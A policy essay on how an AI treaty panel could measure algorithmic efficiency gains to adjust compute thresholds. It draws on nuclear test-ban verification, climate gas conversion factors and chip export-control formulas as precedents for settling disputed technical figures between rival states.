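In its next report, in August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)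 accepts that catastrophic risk was low in July, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reviewer can find miscounts and slanted wording in a submission, but is unlikely to notice an experiment that the developer left out.

Evaluators inside the company can notice gaps more easily, but they depend on the company. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. A treaty could remove that last worry by making access compulsory. But a company that redacts its results to keep them from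 other American developers is unlikely to welcome an evaluator from China, and a Chinese company would probably object to an American one.

Most of the likely errors in the table make the index too low and the threshold too high, which is the more dangerous mistake, and averaging the four figures would not cancel an error they share. The reference runs should provide the legal figure, because only there does the panel count the operations and set the test itself. If an open-weight model, trained without copying, beats every recipe in those runs, the panel has missed something and should raise the index. Evaluators inside companies can then look for better recipes that nobody submitted.

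### A reference run

The panel would run a larger version of Patel and Han's experiment, which combined old and new recipes with old and new data. Their test scores were noisy, so they repeated runs from different random starting points, and the panel would need to do the same.

A treaty version could work like this:

1. On the treaty's first day, the panel archives a recipe, a dataset and a sealed test. It trains the recipe with 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and takes the score at 10^24 as the target.
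2. Every year the parties submit their best recipes and data, and the panel adds the best published ones.
3. The panel tries all of them in small runs, training each recipe once on the first-day data and once on the new data.
4. It trains the most promising recipes at increasing scale and stops when one reaches the target.
5. The index is 10^24 divided by the least compute that reached the target.

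At the chip speed MIRI assumes, a thousand H100s would finish the first step in about 13 days.

The legal index should use the runs on new data, since better data accounts for much of the progress. The runs on first-day data are the control. If most of a recipe's gain comes from its new data, the panel can use the secret reserve questions to check whether the developer tailored that data to the test.

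Suppose the target is 120 points, and the best new recipe scores 112 with 10^22 FLOP and 118 with 3.2 × 10^22. It gains 6 points each time compute rises by a factor of 3.2, so it should reach 120 at about 4.6 × 10^22. The panel checks this by training one more model with that much compute. If the model scores 120, the index is 10^24 / (4.6 × 10^22), or about 22. A one-point error in the score would change the index by about a fifth.

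The panel should start below the target and work up to it, because training with the new recipe at the full 10^24 FLOP would produce a model far stronger than the treaty allows anyone to build. This also keeps the later runs short, since a run of 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP takes about 13 hours on a thousand H100s.

A developer could submit its recipe in sealed form, so that the rival's experts see only the compute used and the final score. The experts would need protection against cheating, so the panel could choose the random numbers with which training starts, which would prevent the developer from starting with a model that is already trained. The panel could also check the FLOP count against the number of chips and the hours they ran. Text copied from a stronger model would be harder to detect, and someone both sides trust would have to inspect the data.

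States would still be tempted to withhold their best recipes. The draft by Scher and colleagues offers a partial remedy, since it already gives inspectors the code and data for supervised runs. If the panel could test those recipes too, a developer could hide a method only by leaving it out of its large legal runs, and would then lose most of the method's commercial value. A government that wanted the method for a secret project might accept that loss.

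### Why small runs can miss a gain

Training a hundred candidate recipes with 10^24 FLOP each would take a thousand H100s more than three years, so the panel has to screen most candidates in small runs. A method that is valuable at the treaty limit may look useless in those runs.

One likely reason is that small models still make mistakes on common words and short phrases, which almost any network design can learn. A design that is better at connecting distant parts of a text starts to help once the model has learned these easy patterns. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because a model that never solves a practice task gets no reward to learn from.

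Suppose a new method has a gain of 0.8 at 10^18 FLOP, which makes it slightly wasteful, but the gain grows by half with every tenfold increase in compute. The gain is then 1.8 at 10^20 FLOP, 4.1 at 10^22 and 9.1 at 10^24. A panel that tested only at 10^18 FLOP would reject the method, and one that tested only up to 10^20 would underestimate the gain at 10^24 by a factor of five. A panel can also overestimate a gain from small runs, as may happen with carefully filtered data.

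Nobody outside the companies knows how much current progress depends on scale. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks to Anthropic's progress over the next twelve months. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) counts this as slight evidence that progress does not depend heavily on scale, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. The evidence is even weaker for a treaty, because Anthropic's training compute is still growing, so methods that need larger runs would not yet have held it back.

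The panel can reduce the problem by testing each candidate at three sizes and keeping those whose advantage grows with size, even if it is small. Testing a hundred candidates at 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP would take about 13 days on the same thousand chips. The panel would still miss a method that begins to help only above 10^23 FLOP. Developers who had trained at that scale before the treaty would be the most likely to know about such a method.

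## How rivals have agreed on disputed technical figures before

In the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop underground tests of nuclear weapons with an explosive yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from thousands of kilometres away, and they argued about the estimates for most of the next sixteen years. The dispute is a useful precedent for an efficiency index because both states had competent scientists, weapon designs to protect and political reasons to prefer one answer.

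Timerbaev (2007), one of the Soviet delegates, recalls in his memoir *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that the negotiators wrote the text in about three weeks and printed it with a blank for the limit. Soviet agencies had wanted a quota instead, allowing one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on down. The delegation dropped that idea partly because it would have required stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept.

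Accounts differ on how the leaders chose the limit. An American official told Timerbaev that the US military wanted 600 kilotons, that the two foreign ministers settled on 200, and that Nixon then asked Brezhnev for 150. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, write that Nixon arrived proposing 100 kilotons and that Henry Kissinger raised it to 150 after the Secretary of Defense insisted. In both accounts, politicians chose the limit and seismologists then had to work out whether anyone was exceeding it.

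The treaty took effect only in 1976, and until then both sides were free to test large warheads. The large warheads the United States tested had two to seven times the yield the treaty would allow. AI developers would have the same reason to rush through their largest training runs between the signing of a treaty and the day it takes effect.

### Estimating yield from ground motion

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, and seismometers around the world record them. Analysts first calculated a magnitude from the fastest waves, called P waves:

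magnitude = log10(A / T) + C

Here A is the largest ground movement in the first few seconds, in nanometres, T is the length of one wave cycle in seconds, and C corrects for the distance to the station. The analysts averaged the results from many stations and converted the average into a yield, Y, in kilotons:

magnitude = a + b × log10(Y) + bias correction

The constants a and b came from past explosions of known yield, mostly American tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. The US government kept its own values secret. For the main Soviet testing area in Kazakhstan, Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, published a formula that already includes the correction:

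magnitude = 4.48 + 0.79 × log10(Y)

This formula gives a magnitude of 6.20 for an explosion of 150 kilotons. Because the scale is logarithmic, an error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third. Efficiency estimates based on capability scores have the same weakness, since a small error in the score produces a large error in the estimated compute.

American officials described the method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that if the true yield was 150 kilotons, 95% of measurements should fall between 75 and 300. Van der Vink and Paine say the original figure referred to a 90% range. They put the equivalent 95% range at about a factor of 2.5, though the bell curve they assume gives about 2.3. The published intervals for AI efficiency contain a similar confusion between 90% and 95%.

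The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains how analysts could do better. P waves, surface waves and a third kind called Lg waves have largely independent random errors. Combining three methods that are each accurate to a factor of two gives

2^(1/√3) = 1.5

Averaging cannot remove an error that all the methods share, such as a wrong assumption about the rock at the test site. To correct such an error, analysts need *calibration*, which means recording an explosion whose yield they know from another source.

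| Method | Error factor | Range for a true yield of 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| P waves alone, uncalibrated | 2 | 75–300 |
| Three kinds of wave, uncalibrated | About 1.5 | 100–225 |
| Three kinds of wave, calibrated | 1.3 | 115–195 |
| Cable beside the explosion | 1.3 | 115–195 |
| Chemical analysis of the debris | 1.1 | 136–165 |

Chemical analysis of the debris was the most accurate method, but it was unsuitable for monitoring a rival because it could reveal how the weapon worked. The two states therefore settled for a less accurate method that protected their designs. Negotiators of an AI treaty face a similar choice, since inspectors could judge a training recipe best by reading it, but that would expose its secrets.

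### How geology led to charges of cheating

The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy in seismic waves. Kazakhstan sits on old, cold rock that transmits the waves well, so an explosion there registers a higher seismic magnitude than an identical one in Nevada. The Office of Technology Assessment puts the difference at 0.3 to 0.4 units.

Suppose the true difference is 0.35. With Sykes's slope of 0.79, an analyst who ignored it would overestimate every Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.79), or 2.8. A legal test of 150 kilotons would appear to be about 417 kilotons. An analyst who corrected for only half the difference would get about 250 kilotons, which would still look like a serious violation.

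The United States had seen this problem on its own territory in 1965, when it exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska. The rock there also transmits waves well, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. Even so, when the treaty took effect in 1976, the Air Force office that monitored Soviet tests began reporting yields well above the limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims.

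In 1977 the office's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction. But according to van der Vink and Paine, the reviewers recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because they wanted to be sure not to underestimate Soviet tests. From 1981 the US government publicly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

The reviewers had good reason to be cautious about a dangerous rival, but they built that caution into their estimate, and officials then treated the result as evidence of what the Soviet Union had done. This is another reason for an AI treaty's technical panel to keep any safety margin out of its estimate. If the panel reported a gain of 4 when its evidence supported 2.8, a rival's experts could find the difference and conclude that the panel was biased.

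The Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection* reports that people who believed the Soviet Union was cheating estimated its largest nuclear tests at 260 to 800 kilotons, while the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Inés Cifuentes found that the seven largest tests from 1976 to 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons. The policy paper *A Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated Soviet violations as established fact. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987), Evernden and Marsh blamed the charges on a failure to account properly for geology.

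The accusers had one argument that did not depend on the bias correction. The largest explosions in Kazakhstan became markedly bigger about two years after the treaty was signed, which could mean that the Soviet Union had at first obeyed the limit and then begun to exceed it. But it could also mean that the Soviet Union had moved its larger permitted tests to Kazakhstan from its Arctic site.

The pattern of tests suggests that the Soviet Union complied with the 150-kiloton limit. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the limit, and the same methods put about as many American tests above it. Random error should produce this pattern when both countries test close to the limit. Using P waves alone, Sykes and colleagues calculated an average yield of 153 kilotons for the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986.

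Some sources for this history are not neutral. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that supported a test ban, and van der Vink had directed the study for Congress, so their article and that study are not independent of each other. But researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons and had no obvious interest in clearing the Soviet Union, also concluded that it was complying.

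### The missing calibration data

The original treaty addressed the geological problem by requiring each side to describe the rock at its test sites and give the yields of two past explosions in each geologically distinct area. But neither side had to provide this data until the treaty was ratified. American senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough, and the measurements could not improve much without the data. The two sides finally exchanged the data in June 1988, twelve years late.

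An AI treaty that delayed the exchange of baseline recipes until ratification could stall in the same way. The parties would do better to exchange the recipes and run the first tests before their legislatures vote.

Many experts also doubted that declared yields would help, because the treaty gave nobody a way to check them. Later evidence suggests that at least some of the declarations were honest. In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of many explosions from 1961 to 1972. Sykes had worked out the relationship between seismic magnitude and yield without using these figures, and the published yields of the three largest explosions he could compare were close to what it predicted. The match might have been far less persuasive if he had used those yields to work out the relationship.

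While they waited, the two governments privately questioned each other about suspicious tests. Timerbaev's list from 1985 shows 13 American and 8 Soviet inquiries. These inquiries kept individual disputes quiet but could not correct a formula that raised new suspicions every year.

Better data might not have ended the argument anyway. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the real disagreement was within the US government, over whether to restrict testing at all. The agencies that judged whether a treaty was verifiable also opposed further limits. In 1988 one official treated uncertainty in the measurement as evidence of cheating, telling Congress that the United States considered a Soviet violation likely because it could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

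Other officials told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might actually have been 300 kilotons. But with an unbiased method accurate to a factor of two, a 300-kiloton explosion would measure 150 or less only about one time in 40. A government planning to cheat would have to expect to be caught, especially if it cheated more than once.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to replace distant seismic measurements with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface measure how quickly it shortens. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so technicians can calculate the yield from the wave's speed.

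The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that calibrated seismology would be about as accurate as CORRTEX, even though CORRTEX sounds more direct. With CORRTEX, an error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the point where the cable is crushed changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons at this size. The estimate also depends on the surrounding rock and the shape of the container holding the bomb.

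CORRTEX requires advance notice of a test, so it cannot detect secret tests and would be useless for policing a complete ban. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues saw this as an advantage, because time spent on CORRTEX delayed a complete ban. In an AI treaty, a state might likewise support a measure such as pretraining loss mainly because it expects that measure to keep the threshold high.

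Specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 and planned a way to compare their methods of measuring nuclear yield, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Each country would explode one device at its own site while both sides measured the yield. The United States exploded the first device in Nevada on 17 August 1988, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988), and the Soviet Union exploded the second at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The agreement required each yield to be between 100 and 150 kilotons.

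The official results remained secret, but figures reached the press:

| Explosion | American on-site reading | Soviet reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 155–163 kilotons | 140 kilotons, from distant seismometers |
| Semipalatinsk | 115 kilotons | 122 kilotons, on site |

At Semipalatinsk the two sides' figures differed by only 6%. In Nevada, the United States appeared to have broken the limit according to the method Washington preferred, but not according to the seismic method it had dismissed. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed this out. Seventeen years later Viktor Mikhailov, who had led the Soviet side of the work, said the Nevada explosion had reached 180 kilotons. According to Timerbaev, the Americans had asked their Soviet colleagues not to discuss it publicly.

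At the time, the State Department said the Nevada test complied with the treaty, and the chief American negotiator said neither side had a problem with it. The readings of 155 to 163 kilotons exceeded the limit by much less than the method's known error, so they did not prove a violation. American officials had been less willing to allow for this error when judging Soviet tests.

After the second explosion, the White House declared in a further statement that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective (Reagan Library, 1988). The two governments signed new verification rules on 1 June 1990. Each side could visit the other's test sites, take rock samples, inspect the bomb's container and measure the shock wave. These readings would also calibrate the seismic measurements. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, and it entered into force in December, sixteen years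 after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it.

The experiment did not lead the two sides to agree on the history of Soviet testing. In February 1990 the US government stopped calling violations "likely" and said only that past evidence had suggested them. But the new rules let each side take its own measurements of the other's tests, so it no longer had to rely on the other's declarations or guess at its geology to judge future compliance.

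The experiment's share of the credit is uncertain. The Soviet Union had become far more open under Gorbachev, and a Soviet official told Paine that Moscow wanted to avoid offending Washington while the two negotiated larger arms agreements. The limit had also lost much of its military importance, because more accurate missiles reduced the need for very large warheads. Private scientists had already shown that joint work was possible. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to place three seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. Joint measurement answered the technical objection, but it might not have done so in 1982, when neither government was likely to let the other in.

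### Why efficiency is harder to settle than yield

Reference training runs would be the AI counterpart of the joint explosions, but they would settle less of the dispute. An explosion releases a definite amount of energy, so scientists using different methods can get closer to the same answer. A gain in algorithmic efficiency has no definite size until the parties choose a baseline model, a reference task and a compute scale. Two panels that chose differently could report threefold and ninefold gains without either making a mistake.

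Even nuclear yield needed some conventions. A kiloton originally meant the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, but estimates of that energy varied, and a "ton" could mean several different weights. American scientists therefore fixed the kiloton at 10^12 calories. The Soviet Union adopted the same figure, though neither side precisely defined how quickly energy had to be released to count. That ambiguity could change the yield only slightly, whereas the choice to include or exclude better training data could change an efficiency index several times over.

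Once the parties have agreed on definitions, the comparison becomes much closer. Two teams that use the same training recipe, data and test should need nearly the same amount of compute. Any remaining disagreements would be about measurement, and repeating the run could reduce them.

Unlike a seismic calibration, an efficiency measurement also starts to go out of date as soon as researchers find a better method. The rock under Kazakhstan did not change during the treaty, so one good calibration could improve the estimates of both past and future tests. But calibrations were less general than they first appeared. Sykes found that the relationship between P-wave magnitude and yield varied across the Kazakh testing area, and he had to divide the area into three parts to get the most precise estimates. Similarly, an efficiency gain measured at 10^20 FLOP may not apply at 10^24 FLOP.

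Concealment is a more serious problem for an AI treaty than for a nuclear test ban. A large nuclear test shakes the ground, and a state cannot weaken that signal by choosing what data to submit, although it can muffle a small explosion in an underground cavity. An efficient training method produces no such signal, so a laboratory can make the index too low just by withholding the method.

Measurement errors also have different consequences in the two cases. Mismeasuring a nuclear test did not change the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. Under an indexing rule, the estimate sets the limit, so underestimating efficiency gains would leave it too high for every developer. The nuclear treaty's supporting documents could allow a state one or two slight, accidental breaches a year because a small excess in one test did not change the limit for the next.

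The study for Congress proposed a nuclear limit that would fall over time. The two states would begin at 10 kilotons, build a monitoring network designed for 1 or 2 kilotons, and lower the limit once experience showed that the network worked. They never adopted the plan, but the same sequence would suit an AI treaty, since the parties could set up monitoring for a lower compute threshold before the index required one.

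### Conversion factors for greenhouse gases

Climate treaties offer a better precedent for choosing definitions. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol limited the combined emissions of six kinds of greenhouse gas, so governments needed a way to add them up. They used *global warming potential*, which compares the warming effect of a tonne of each gas with that of a tonne of carbon dioxide over a chosen period.

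The choice of period makes a large difference for methane because it leaves the atmosphere in roughly a decade, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. In its 2013 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave methane a value of 84 over 20 years and 28 over 100 years. The 100-year figure is uncertain by about 40% in either direction. Better measurements could narrow that range, but governments would still have to decide which period matters more.

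The Kyoto parties chose a 100-year time horizon and adopted the values in the IPCC's 1995 report, which gave methane a factor of 21. Under Article 5 of the protocol, any revision would apply only to commitment periods adopted after that revision. Governments used a factor of 25 for 2013 to 2020, and later 28 for reporting under the Paris Agreement.

The table shows total emissions under each choice for a hypothetical country that emits 1,000 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 10 million tonnes of methane.

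| Methane factor | Total, in million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent |
|---|---|
| 21 (100 years, 1995 report) | 1,210 |
| 28 (100 years, 2013 report) | 1,280 |
| 84 (20 years, 2013 report) | 1,840 |

Updating the science changes the total by about 6%, while changing the period raises it by about 44%. If governments had argued about the period every year, they might never have agreed on whether anyone was meeting a target. They settled the period in advance and accepted a figure that was sometimes out of date so that the rules would stay the same until the next round.

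An AI treaty could likewise fix the reference task, the baseline and the treatment of training data for several years, and apply any changes only to later periods. It should not also fix the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, because an error in a yearly rate compounds, unlike the roughly constant error from an outdated methane factor.

### Performance formulas in export controls

Governments that restrict exports of powerful computers have repeatedly had to change how they measure performance. In the 1990s the United States and its partners used a formula called *composite theoretical performance*, which scored each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second. The formula counted several kinds of arithmetic and gave less weight to operations on shorter numbers. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the United States raised its limit for civilian buyers in countries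 such as Russia and China from 7,000 in 1996 to 190,000 in 2002.

In 2006 it replaced the formula with *adjusted peak performance*. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states that includes Russia but not China, had already agreed on the change. The new measure counts only operations on decimal numbers of at least 64 bits. It multiplies the speed of vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, by 0.9 and that of other processors by 0.3. A computer that performs 10 trillion of these operations a second therefore scores 9 if it uses vector processors and 3 if it uses other processors.

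This formula measured AI chips poorly because they do most of their calculations with much shorter numbers. In October 2022 the United States added a separate rule that multiplied a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length of the numbers in bits. Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. But the rule covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version with the same computing speed and a slower connection. A year later the United States dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance relative to chip size.

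An AI treaty could also count compute by multiplying by the length of the numbers. But the history suggests that any formula may not last long. Developers will look for gains that the reference task does not measure, as Nvidia did with the connection speed, and the parties will eventually need another task.

Replacing a flawed formula would be harder for rivals than it was for the United States, which could write its chip rule and correct it within a year without China's agreement. Under a treaty, a state that benefited from a flaw could refuse to fix it. The parties would therefore need to agree at the start on what evidence would require a new formula, and to calculate results under both the old and new formulas before switching.

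### The Group of Scientific Experts

Seismologists began preparing to monitor a complete nuclear test ban twenty years before one existed. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which Sweden had proposed, to work out how countries could exchange seismic data. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War took part, and the group kept meeting while the United States was accusing the Soviet Union of violating the 150-kiloton limit.

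The group survived partly because its mandate was limited to designing methods for collecting and sharing data. It did not rule on whether a particular country had broken a treaty, so members could agree on how a station should record a signal without embarrassing their governments.

They also tested their plans, starting with a worldwide trial in 1984 in which participants mainly exchanged short lists of measurements over weather services' communication links. A second trial in 1991 added the full recordings of ground motion, and a third began in 1995. When governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996, they could base its seismic network on a system that scientists had already tried. The treaty also kept the group's division of labour, in which an international centre processes the data and the member states judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

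Technical preparation could not produce political agreement, and the treaty has still not entered into force. An AI panel would also find it harder to stay out of politics, because its efficiency figure would change the legal threshold directly. Before a treaty exists, though, the figure would have no legal effect, and neither government would have anything to lose from it. American and Chinese researchers could spend several years calculating a trial index from published training recipes and comparing their results.

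## Designing a panel whose figure both sides could accept

Under an indexing rule, whoever calculates the efficiency index also sets the legal threshold for two rival powers. No treaty draft assigns this calculation to a particular body, but the drafts create councils and technical staffs with power over the thresholds. A panel would have to work inside or beside them.

### The bodies in the treaty drafts

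Scher and colleagues propose a political body, the Executive Council, and a permanent staff, the Coalition Technical Body. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can admit others. A Director-General runs the Technical Body, which has divisions for tasks such as tracking chips, checking how people use them, and controlling research. The Director-General can create and close divisions, so an efficiency panel could start as one of them, but a later Director-General could shut it down.

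Every new Council decision needs both states' agreement, and either state can veto any Technical Body decision. The text is unclear on whether this veto covers the Director-General's thirty-day emergency changes to the thresholds.

These rules let a state put pressure on the panel without disputing its measurements. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years and can renew the appointment once. Dismissing the Director-General takes both states' votes, so one state can't remove a Director-General whose figures it dislikes, but it can refuse a second term. It can also block the budget, which Council members fund and adopt by consensus. A single longer term and several years of funding paid in advance would remove most of this leverage.

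Scher and colleagues give each state a veto because they think no agreement is viable without both states, and they keep the Council small so that it can change the rules quickly. For similar reasons, each state would verify compliance for itself, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their missile treaties. To help, the Technical Body would share information about declared training runs with both governments. Two national teams measuring efficiency in parallel would fit easily into this design.

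The version on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies creates a wider agency. All member states meet at least once a year, with one vote each. A 15-member council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. If the council can't reach consensus within 24 hours on a new threshold the agency proposes, a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could change the threshold over the objections of both the United States and China. This avoids deadlock, but neither power seems likely to accept it. The agency would also keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation, so national teams would have less information to work from.

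### The bodies that already exist

The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research once a year, without recommending policies. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, does similar work. Governments nominate advisers for the report, but its writers control the content. A network of national AI institutes, founded in November 2024, develops testing methods, which its members have tried together on the same models.

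Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two governments also agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits and to set up a line for reporting serious incidents. Neither has made clear which incidents would count.

| Body | What it does | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Summarises research | Voted against the list of members in February 2026, though it includes American scientists | Chinese scientists are members |
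| *International AI Safety Report* | Summarises research on risks | Took part in the first edition, declined to back the second | Backed the second edition |
| Network of AI institutes | Develops and compares tests | Founding member | Not a founding member |
| US–China dialogue | Exchanges views and warnings | Takes part | Takes part |

None of these bodies measures training efficiency, and none can order a training run or demand a developer's records. The network's technical work comes closest, but it began without China. The UN panel has members from both countries, but the United States opposed it. Of the four, only the dialogue has the backing of both governments, and neither has announced any scientific staff for it. A treaty panel would therefore have to be new, though it could borrow people and testing methods from the others.

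### Who should sit on the panel

A panel with equal numbers from each side looks fair but can deadlock. Adding members from third countries gives the panel a way to break ties, as long as both sides regard those members as neutral. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would not be a suitable panel, because three of them belong to NATO.

Suppose the panel has five experts from each side and three from elsewhere. Each could submit a sealed estimate, and the panel could adopt the median instead of arguing towards a consensus. If one side's five experts put the yearly gain at 2, the other side's five put it at 5, and the three outsiders put it at 2.8, 3 and 3.4, the median is 3. An expert who reports 50 instead of 5 does not change the median, so exaggerating has little point. But the outsiders effectively decide the figure, and the two sides would fight over who they were. The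 two sides should therefore choose the outsiders before the first measurement, perhaps by taking turns to strike names from a common list, and appoint them for long terms.

The panel could be made up of government delegates or independent experts. Delegates can commit their governments, but they follow instructions. Independent experts are freer, but many of the people who understand large training runs work, or hope to work, for the companies the threshold would restrict. The best arrangement is probably to have experts produce the estimate and let delegates attend and ask questions, but not edit the result.

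If the panel needs consensus on its figure, every member has a veto, and a state that benefits from the existing threshold would have good reason to use it. Voting avoids this, but the losing side may say it was simply outnumbered. Publishing dissents would help. A dissenting team would have to give its own figure and show its calculation in the same form as the majority, so that other scientists could check where the two diverge.

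Dissents also create a record of how the teams' figures differ over time. If the two teams' errors were random, the same team would report the lower figure every year in only about one in 16 five-year periods. A longer run would suggest either political pressure or a real difference in method, as with the failure to correct for geology in the dispute over Soviet nuclear tests, but the record alone could not show which.

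### Fixing the method before anyone sees the results

Even honest analysts make choices that affect the answer, such as how many attempts each training recipe gets, whether to discard a run that crashed and restarted, and how to draw a curve through noisy scores. Suppose the best estimate of the yearly gain is 3.2, and three such choices can each move the result by 17% in either direction. Without falsifying anything, a team that always chose the lenient option would report about 2, and a team that always chose the strict one would report about 5.

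The two sides can prevent this by writing the whole analysis in advance, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. They would agree on the target score, the number of repeated runs, the treatment of failures and the code that turns scores into an index. They could then test the code on invented results to make sure it gives the same answer on both sides' machines. Once the real runs began, neither side could change the method for that year.

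Parallel teams are still useful when the method is fixed, because each government will trust its own scientists more than a common staff, and two independent measurements expose mistakes that one team would miss. The teams should submit their figures and training logs on the same day, before either has seen the other's, because a team that reports second can choose a figure that shifts the result in its favour.

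### One team reports 2 and the other 5

Suppose the lenient state's team reports that efficiency doubled in the treaty's first year, and the strict state's team reports that it rose fivefold. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 5 × 10^23 under the first figure and 2 × 10^23 under the second.

If each team's measurement is typically off by a factor of 1.5 and the errors are independent, honest teams would differ by a factor of 2.5 or more about one year in nine, so a gap that large does not prove that anyone cheated. The parties need to agree on a rule for such years before they know which side it will favour.

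| Rule | Yearly gain | Threshold after one year | Threshold after three such years | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the two gains | 3.5 | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Exaggeration, mainly by the strict side |
| Midpoint of the two thresholds | 2.9 | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Exaggeration, mainly by the lenient side |
| Geometric mean | 3.2 | 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP | Exaggeration by either side |
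| Final-offer arbitration | 2 or 5 | 5 × 10^23 or 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.25 × 10^23 or 8 × 10^21 FLOP | Guessing what the arbitrator thinks |
| Joint test | Whatever the runs show | Depends on the runs | Depends on the runs | Producing a recipe that works |

The first two rows both split the difference, but they give different thresholds. The geometric mean gives the same answer whether the parties average gains or thresholds, which makes it the best of the three averages. But under all three, a team benefits from overstating its case.

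Suppose the treaty allows reports only between 1 and 10, and each state wants the final figure to match its own honest estimate. Under the midpoint of gains, the lenient state reports 1 and the strict state reports 9, so the figure is 5, which is the strict state's honest estimate. Under the geometric mean, the lenient state reports 1 and the strict state reports 10, which gives 3.2. That happens to be the geometric mean of their honest estimates, 2 and 5, but the figure is determined by the treaty's limits. If their honest estimates were 3 and 8, they would still report 1 and 10, and the figure would still be 3.2.

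#### Final-offer arbitration

In final-offer arbitration, which American baseball uses for salary disputes, each side names a figure and an arbitrator must choose one of the two. The arbitrator picks whichever is closer to their own estimate. If that estimate is 3, an offer of 2 beats an offer of 5, because 2 is off by a factor of 1.5 and 5 by a factor of 1.67. The strict state, which offered 5, would have won with an offer of 4, which is off by a factor of only 1.33. Extreme offers tend to lose, so both sides have a reason to be moderate.

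How moderate they become depends on how well they can predict the arbitrator. Suppose one state simply wants the figure as high as possible and the other wants it as low as possible. Both expect the arbitrator's estimate to follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with spread σ. A higher offer brings the strict state more if it wins but makes winning less likely. When neither side can do better by changing its offer,

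ln(higher offer / lower offer) = σ × √(2π)

If the arbitrator's estimate is typically off by a factor of 1.5, then σ is 0.41 and the offers end up a factor of 2.8 apart. That is slightly wider than the factor of 2.5 between 2 and 5, so arbitration alone would not bring the teams together. To bring the offers within a factor of 1.5, the arbitrator's estimate would have to be typically off by no more than about 18%. An arbitrator could hardly be that accurate without their own measurements, and the obvious source is a test that both sides have watched.

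#### A joint test

A joint test can settle more than averaging the two teams' figures can, because a successful training run proves that a gain is possible. The index follows the best recipe, so if the strict state's recipe reaches the target with 2 × 10^23 FLOP in the test, the gain is at least 5. The other team's figure of 2 would show only that it had not found as good a recipe, and averaging the two figures would understate the gain shown by the test.

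The higher figure may still be wrong if the strict team undercounted its compute, trained on text from a stronger model, or prepared its model for the test. The two teams would therefore rerun both training recipes on machines they guard together. At the chip speed MIRI assumes, a thousand H100s would need a little over two days for the smaller run and about six for the larger one. Doing each run three times would take about three and a half weeks.

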